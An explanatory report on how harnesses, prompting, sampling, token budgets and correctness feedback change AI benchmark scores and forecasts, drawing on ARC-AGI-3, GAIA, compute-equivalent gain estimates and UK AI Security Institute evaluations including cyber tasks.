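OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on these games in the official results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

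OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which condenses a long history into a shorter one. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface, and each model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, and the table shows four of them.

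| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

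ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because every model faces the same conditions, so a difference in score reflects the models and not the features their developers supply. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixed a better model with a better harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

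The same interface can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it tests them in conditions they were not trained for. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the argument in July was also about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. The Standard scores are better for following a trend across models, and the 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do.

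Outsiders report a similar jump for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in the official results. Strands Agents reports that its open-source, general-purpose harness scored 99.95% with the same model and completed all levels. The two scores probably do not cover the same games, because outside developers normally have access only to the public ones. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia also let Opus 5 clear every level.

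### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Most of these cases are flawed as evidence because people tend to publish a new harness when it works. A fairer test fixes the harnesses and hypotheses in advance and runs every model with every harness. Starace (2026) did this with five models and three harnesses in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each question.

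In the ReAct harness, one model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model proposes steps as the planner, carries them out as the actor, and decides as the rater whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-executor harness, the model writes a full plan first and then follows it. The table shows accuracy on Level 2, excluding runs affected by a software fault.

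| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

The 28-point gap for Opus is best read as an upper estimate. The fault hit only Claude models, and mostly with the two planning harnesses. Counting the affected runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, which is harsh because the model did not cause the fault. But leaving them out may make the planning harnesses look better than they are, because the fault tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, and long runs are probably harder.

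The ReAct harness also had different tools, with a web browser in place of web search and no text editor, so comparisons with it can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the way of working. The two planning harnesses had the same tools. Opus's scores on them differed by only about one point, Gemini's by 11 and Haiku's by 26.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for the Claude family at Level 1, where the gap between harnesses was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest of the three gained as much as the weakest. A strong model gets most easy questions right in any harness, which leaves little room for improvement. On harder tasks, the gap doesn't reliably shrink as models get stronger. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap at Level 2, at 6 points, but Gemini's was 17, so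 the pattern may depend more on the developer than on the model's strength. All models ran with reasoning off, and the results could differ with it on.

The choice of harness can change which model scores higher. Gemini was 14 points ahead of Opus with ReAct, but Opus was about eight points ahead with planner-actor-rater. If the faulty runs count as failures, Gemini stays ahead there too. The most accurate combination, Gemini with planner-executor, was also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. On Level 2, planner-executor averaged 6.4 tool calls per attempt, compared with 22 for ReAct.

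Starace also cites earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Anthropic released two versions of the model under that name in 2024, so part of the gap may come from different weights.

### Does the gain belong to the model or the harness?

A sceptic could say that these gains come from the people who wrote the prompts and harnesses. Greenblatt had the idea of searching through programs and wrote the software that checked them, while GPT-4o only supplied guesses. In the extreme case, a harness that contained the answers could give any model a perfect score.

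The technology blog Noqta describes a test in which ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness built around particular public games. The model scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The first score clearly reflects what the harness's builder knew about that game.

If the objection is right, a gain should vanish on tasks the builder has not seen. Nori and colleagues checked this by setting aside 20% of each medical dataset before they designed Medprompt. With Medprompt, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest. They then tried the method on eight exams in other fields, such as law, accounting and electrical engineering. It raised scores by 7.3 points over asking the bare question, compared with 7.1 points in medicine. Medprompt therefore contains little knowledge of medicine. But it needs a set of solved questions to draw examples from, so some of the gain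 comes from outside the model.

A planner-executor harness supplies a way of working, but the model has to be good enough to write a sound plan and carry it out. In the GAIA study, this harness raised Opus from 56% to 82% but lowered Haiku from 31% to 24%. If all the knowledge were in the harness, the weaker model should have benefited about as much as the stronger one.

The case for crediting the model is clearest for Astra, because the Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and mainly gives the model access to its earlier thinking. According to Noqta, ARC-AGI's creator François Chollet rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user of the developer's interface. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that standard. The program searches on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 fall between benchmark-specific harnesses and general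 settings. Checking a guess against the examples works for any puzzle in the format, but the builders knew the format and designed their systems around it.

Models can now also write some of the software that harness builders used to supply. ARC Prize gave Astra a workspace where it could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then one for combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize counts such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter. But Astra wrote these programs itself, so no human builder supplied the knowledge of the game in them.

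Whether the model or the harness deserves credit for a result matters more for some questions than for others. A safety tester who wants to know whether a released model can help someone carry out an attack should count any harness that an attacker could build or download, regardless of who came up with it. Someone comparing two models needs to use the same harness for both, or at least put equal effort into finding a good one for each. A forecaster may need the score with the original harness or with a later one, depending on how the question defines a model's score.

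## Prompting and sampling gains expressed as training compute

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's GSM8K score by 39 points, and Microsoft's prompts raised GPT-4's MMLU score by 3.7 points. These gains can't be compared directly, because a point is much easier to score on some benchmarks than on others. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a common unit, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

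### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a method is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the method's effect. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the method.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, now with the method.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the method would need to reach *p\**.
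4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Ideally, developers would have trained all the models compute-optimally, with the balance of model size and training text that gives the best performance for a given amount of compute.

For example, on GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 9.6% with the standard prompt (*p*) and 29.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt (*p\**). PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored only 17.9% with the standard prompt. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the larger model took 540/62, or about 9, times as much. It still scored below the smaller model with chain-of-thought prompting, so the gain from the prompt is equivalent to more than about 9 times the training compute. Nobody knows the exact value, because Google never trained a PaLM large enough to score 29.9% with the standard prompt.

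The table gives some of the main estimates. The inference cost is a multiple of what the same model needs without the method.

| Method | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Several | Above 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | GSM8K | Above 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
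| Data cleaning and voting | Two mathematics and science benchmarks | Above 2,000 | About 10% | Over 64 times |
| Few-shot examples | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | Above 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools | Factual questions, mathematics | Above 20 | 0.1% | No increase |

The tenfold increase in inference compute for chain of thought comes from the worked steps in the prompts by Wei and colleagues, which were up to ten times as long as the answers. Using a verifier takes 200 times the compute because the generator writes 100 solutions and the verifier then reads them all.

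The row on data cleaning describes Google's Minerva. Google trained PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary cleaning removes, and then used majority voting. The extra training took about a tenth as much compute as the original training and added new knowledge, so most of this gain did not come from a latent capability of PaLM.

### How firm the estimates are

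Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took scores from other researchers' papers, so they could compare only model sizes that had already been tested. Their figure of 9 for chain of thought is the ratio of training compute between the two largest PaLM models. Extending a straight line through those models' standard-prompt scores, which rise by 8.3 points for a factor of 8.7 in compute, gives a gain of about 200 for the 62-billion-parameter model.

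Such lines are unreliable over long distances. When Davidson and colleagues fitted one to Minerva's results, they got a gain of 1.2 million on MATH and 2,400 on OCWCourses, a set of university-level science problems, and considered some of these figures implausibly high. The "above 2,000" in the table rests on this extrapolation. The direct comparison, in which the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on both benchmarks, shows only that the gain from the extra training was at least 67.

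A lower bound of this kind can also be too high. Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. A better-trained model would have scored higher without written steps, so the steps would have added less. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate using Lanham and colleagues' 2023 results for models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, which were probably better trained. On seven benchmarks, the gain from chain of thought was only between 1.2 (MMLU) and 2 (HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense). On an eighth, AQuA, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless. AQuA was the only mathematics benchmark of the eight, and the low gains on the others agree with what Sprague and colleagues found about where written steps help. The bound of "above 9" therefore applies only to PaLM on certain tasks.

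The figures don't carry over from one task to another either. Minerva's estimated gain was a factor of 6 on GSM8K, 12 on the science questions in MMLU, and 1.2 million on MATH, all with the same model and method. A model fine-tuned to use tools, including a translation system, gained a factor of over 20 on factual questions and nothing on translation. Part of the reason is that when a score hardly rises with training compute, even a small improvement from a prompt corresponds to an enormous factor. The factor has no meaning for tasks that no model can attempt without a harness, and Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for most harnesses.

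The reported gains are also somewhat selected, because researchers tend to publish a method on the benchmarks where it works best, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain among the model pairs they could compare on each benchmark. They suspect that using several methods on the same task yields less than the product of their gains. Most importantly, a verifier for word problems helps a model only with word problems, whereas more training compute improves it at nearly everything. A small PaLM with a gain of 9 on GSM8K therefore doesn't match a large PaLM in general ability.

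### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

All but one of the methods in the table require extra inference compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers. This suggests that a developer could reach the same score with a smaller training run and more computation per answer. The clearest early measurement of this tradeoff comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move.

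Jones then varied the size of the search at test time, from 1 to 512 positions per move, without retraining. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute let a player match the same opponents with about 15 times less search. This ratio held at every skill level he plotted, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected test-time compute to be worth much less than this. He attributed the result to the fact that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. His largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, some three million times less than GPT-3, so the result needed checking on language models.

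Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, reanalysed the Hex data and added other techniques. For each technique, they estimated how far training and inference compute can be traded for each other before the returns become very poor.

| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model trained on more text | 16 times | 5 times |
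| Tree search in Hex | 40 times | 40 times |
| Pruning (deleting weights that matter little) | About 10 times | About 10 times |
| Many samples, few submissions allowed | 10 times | 28 times |
| Many samples, cheap and unlimited checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Chain of thought | No estimate | No estimate |

For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. For tasks with several sequential steps, they expected that 100 to 1,000 times as much could make up for a hundredfold cut. Larger exchanges should be possible only where a program can check answers with little compute, as with computer code and formal proofs. They had little confidence in the last sampling row of the table, because it extends a curve to twice the range of the data. On Minerva's mathematics results, extra samples eventually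 stopped helping even when one correct sample was enough to count a problem as solved.

A later comparison of language models found a rate similar to the one in Hex. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two groups of models on GPQA. To score 70%, the group with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the group with ten times more needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, compared with 15 in Hex, though MIRI reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord summarises the earlier work as a rule that ten times the inference compute is often worth between 3 and 10 times the pre-training compute.

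These rates compare two different models, whereas the inference figures that Davidson and colleagues list compare a model with itself. This matters because a small model uses less compute per token. PaLM with 62 billion parameters writes up to ten times as many tokens when it works in steps, but each token takes about a ninth of the compute of one from the 540-billion model. In total it uses roughly the same inference compute as the larger model answering directly, and scores 12 points higher. By the same arithmetic, verification cut training compute by a factor of 26 for about eight times the inference compute. Both trade-offs are more favorable than the one Jones found in Hex. Chain of thought is a one-time change from a very poor way of using a model to a good one, and Villalobos and Atkinson left it out of their estimates partly because it is either on or off.

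Outside a limited range, extra training compute hardly replaces inference compute, and vice versa. In Hex, larger networks alone could not play perfectly, and the range shrank to nothing as players approached perfect play. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the usual range at a few orders of magnitude. Techniques that work in different ways can be combined, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless answers are easy to check.

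Whether to sample more instead of training a larger model depends on how often people use the model. GPT-3's training took as much compute as generating about 10^12 tokens. Drawing 100 solutions of 200 tokens for each of 1,000 test questions takes 2 × 10^7 tokens, or 0.002% of the training compute. A tester who wants to know what the weights can do therefore needs far less compute for heavy sampling than for training a model 26 times as large. A company that serves the public has the opposite incentive. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that 300 million people asking one question a day would use about ten times more compute in a year than it takes to train a model of GPT-3's size. They expected companies to offer versions that take little compute to run, and to keep more capable versions that take more compute in limited use.

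Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits one scaling law to training and inference compute and concludes that test-time sampling favours overtraining, that is, training a smaller model on more text than the usual recipe recommends. Ord argues that high inference costs are a lasting burden because users incur them with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly.

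### What forecasts based on training compute left out

Some long-range forecasters estimate how much compute a human-level AI system would need and then ask when that much will be affordable. The earliest considered only inference compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their predictions on how many operations per second the human brain performs. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) instead asked how much compute it would take to train such a system. Her median date for transformative AI (TAI) was 2050.

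Her formula for the training requirement is

Train FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* *P*^*α*

- *F* is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate is about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain.
- *H* is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before it can learn whether it did well.
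- *K* *P*^*α* is the number of such horizons in the training data. It grows with the number of parameters, *P*, which she puts at around 3 × 10^14.

Inference compute enters the formula through *F*, but only to set the model's size. Cotra derives *P* from *F* by assuming that the model runs at human speed, with between 0.1 and 10 rounds of calculation per second. A larger *F* therefore means a larger model and a larger training requirement. The formula doesn't allow a smaller model to make up for its size by thinking for longer or trying many times, as chain of thought, voting and search do. Cotra did allow for new ideas that lower the training requirement each year, but these help models trained later and don't improve a model that already exists.

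The omission makes the forecast too late, though perhaps not by much. Her median training requirement ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon length. Inference compute might replace two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, which is a modest correction relative to that range of seven.

These gains matter far more in forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. Suppose a forecaster in early 2022 had plotted the standard-prompt GSM8K scores of PaLM's three sizes against training compute and extended the line. The line would have implied that a score of 56.9% needed about 26,000 times the compute of the largest PaLM. That model reached 56.9% when its prompt included worked steps. The line exaggerates the error because PaLM's scores were rising faster at larger sizes, but no reasonable curve through the three points would have put 56.9% within reach of the existing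 model.

The error should be smaller for current models. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla used neither written steps nor search, so extra inference compute could improve them the most. The release scores of reasoning models already include much of that gain.

### Converting a gain into years

A forecaster can turn a compute-equivalent gain into time by asking how long training compute takes to grow by the same factor. If the gain is *G* and training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then

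years = log *G* / log *g*

Between 2020 and 2024, the compute used to pre-train language models (the main training run on general text) grew about fivefold a year. At that rate, a ninefold gain is worth log 9 / log 5, or about 1.4 years of growth. Growth may have slowed since, so the table also shows the result for threefold annual growth.

| Gain | Example | Years at 5 times a year | Years at 3 times a year |
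|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Chain of thought on MMLU, second estimate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Chain of thought on HellaSwag, second estimate | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 9 | Chain of thought on GSM8K | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 26 | Verification on GSM8K | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | Data cleaning and voting on MATH | 4.7 | 6.9 |

Because the conversion uses the logarithm of the gain, a large error in the gain produces a moderate error in time. If chain of thought were worth a factor of 200 on GSM8K instead of 9, the estimate would rise from 1.4 to 3.3 years.

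The result is how long a forecaster would have to wait for a model to get the same score without the method, if only compute improved. Training methods also improve, so the actual wait would be shorter. A gain of 1.4 years raises the trend line once without making it steeper, unless the method helps larger models more, as written steps did in 2022. The figure also applies to only one benchmark. The same prompt could match the gain from more than a year of compute growth on a mathematics benchmark and from a few weeks on a general knowledge benchmark.

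### The best attainable score for a training budget

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* that training compute predicts the top of the range of scores fairly well, even though elicitation and fine-tuning can move a score this much. They used results on six benchmarks from about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested open models, most of which other developers had fine-tuned in various ways. For a given pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of the models stay below, which they call the capability boundary, instead of the average score. They chose 98% over the maximum because the data contain many outliers.

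The boundary follows an S-shaped curve:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *βz*)))

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training FLOP, *y*₀ is the lowest level, *L* is the height of the rise, and *a* and *β* set its position and steepness. The table shows the boundary at 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Stable over time? |
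|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Mostly |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

To test whether the curve was stable, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods between 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and measured the share of models from the next period that stayed below it. On four benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is mild because the periods after the first are only three months long. A stronger test used about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026.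 The old curves still lay above nearly all the best results, except in mathematics.

Compute explains less of this than the fit might suggest. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

The relation did not hold for mathematics because the boundary kept rising at the same compute, mainly among models with the most compute. The IFEval boundary shifted less, and mostly in the earliest comparison. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift in mathematics to algorithmic progress, and their comparison of models before and after fine-tuning shows why the shift would appear there. On MMLU-Pro, models fresh from pre-training already score close to the boundary, so later training can add little. On MATH and IFEval they score far below it, so better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can raise scores much more. By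 a separate estimate based on model size, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems over the period covered by the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

Leaked test questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this on AIME 2025, but their test uses MATH scores as the yardstick, so it can't rule out leaks from MATH itself.

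Zhang and colleagues tested every model with the same leaderboard procedure, so the "attainable" boundary reflects the best fine-tuning that developers had found, but not what majority voting, a verifier or a better harness would add to the same weights. For a knowledge benchmark, those methods mostly add little, so a forecaster can use the curve almost unchanged. For mathematics, the 53.9% is probably too low, because better training has already raised the boundary and extra sampling could raise individual models' scores further.

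## How the token budget changes scores and the measured pace of progress

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. It can keep trying for hours, so testers set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens for one attempt. If the agent reaches the limit before it finishes, the attempt usually counts as a failure.

The token limit alone can determine whether an agent succeeds. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts at construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. When the researchers doubled the limit on two of these tasks, without changing the limit stated in the instructions, successes rose from 1 of 8 attempts to 4 of 4.

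### A score as one point on a curve

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task. It succeeds after 0.4 million tokens in the first, 3 million in the second and 8 million in the third, and it never succeeds in the other two. Its score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million, and a published score is one of these figures.

The whole curve for *N* attempts is

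*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ_i *s_i* · 1(*κ_i* ≤ *t*)

Here *s_i* is the best score that attempt *i* reaches, *κ_i* is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, and the last factor is 1 if *κ_i* is within the budget *t* and 0 otherwise. A tester can run every attempt once with a large budget and read off the scores for all smaller budgets. Because the formula keeps the best result, the curve never falls as the budget grows, even if the agent finds the right answer and then abandons it.

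When models are compared at different token budgets, one can score higher because it performs better at the same number of tokens, because it uses more tokens, or both. Toby Ord separated these effects for a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. On the hardest MATH problems, the trained version scored only 6 points higher at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of its lead came from using more tokens.

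### The study by McFadyen and colleagues

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Three were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and three were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They used the same simple ReAct harness throughout, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions, and departed from usual practice in three ways:

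1. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which they describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. The count includes everything the model reads, and an agent rereads its history at every step. By their estimate, 250 steps on a software benchmark use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step.
2. They used compaction whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens.
3. They let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. If three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer, a second model ended the attempt.

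The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and the study's budget. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, which makes the rows comparable.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget | Study's budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
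| TerminalBench 2.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

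TerminalBench's gain seems small only because its budget grew by a factor of 1.4. Measured from a lower starting point, the gain is much larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The fair starting point depends on what budgets other testers use, which they often don't report. Of 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks and AISI's cyber tests, 42 gave no token limit.

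The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so the average gain is about 1.4 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

#### Where the curves flatten

The researchers called a curve flat if it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

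On HLE, no model levelled off before the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback on their answers, five of the six models levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, which isn't surprising because its average slope is right at the threshold.

#### Cybersecurity tasks

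McFadyen and colleagues also used data that AISI had already collected on two cyber tests. The first is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted them with up to 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at that limit. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

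AISI had reported this pattern in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Before November 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

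An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. The cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes, falls at first as the budget grows because more attempts succeed. Beyond some point it rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

### What feedback on correctness does to a score

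McFadyen and colleagues ran every benchmark in the main study in two conditions. In the first, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the second, an oracle with access to the right answer told the model whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one.

Feedback helped most on HLE. Between the first submission and the best one, the score rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

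Someone who asks a model an HLE question normally doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the model when to try again. The HLE score with feedback therefore measures how often a model finds the answer if somebody rejects every wrong one. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE because a model could have guessed one option after another until it got the right one.

The condition without feedback doesn't match ordinary use either, because the formula gives credit if any submission is correct. Both conditions therefore measure whether a model ever submits a correct answer. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, though the effect of larger token budgets stayed much the same. Solve rates fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

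Noise in the grading may also account for some of the 14 points that models gained on HealthBench by resubmitting. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers, and its grades differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The errors were about equally common in both directions, so they would cancel in a plain average. They don't cancel when the score is the best of several submissions, because the highest-scoring one is more likely to be an answer the grader overrated.

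Correctness feedback is realistic in computer security because an attacker who breaks into a system can see that it worked. AISI collected all the cyber scores with feedback, so those scores are closer to what an actual user could achieve than the HLE scores are.

### Time horizons

A benchmark percentage is hard to project into the future because it stops at 100%. Many forecasters prefer the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and the model may take far less.

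METR, a research non-profit that estimates horizons for software tasks, fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It assumes that the probability of success falls with the logarithm of human time:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as *t* grows. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

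Time horizon estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a penalty term in its own fit had made the curves slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. For tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly affects how difficult the task is for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

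AISI applies the method to its capture-the-flag tasks, using a success rate of 80%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and that the lengths of the other tasks are estimates. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. AISI acknowledged that the 2.5-million-token limit understates what models can do, but kept it to compare models over time.

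### Faster growth at a larger budget

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI recalculated the horizons with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The doubling times in days come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, which describes AISI's charts. The article lists GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 among the models tested.

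| Estimate | Tokens per task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, models since late 2024 | 2.5 million | 4.7 months (143 days) | 6 times |
| Later, models of the past year | 2.5 million | 67 to 91 days | 16 to 44 times |
| Later, models of the past year | 50 million | 40 to 50 days | 160 to 560 times |

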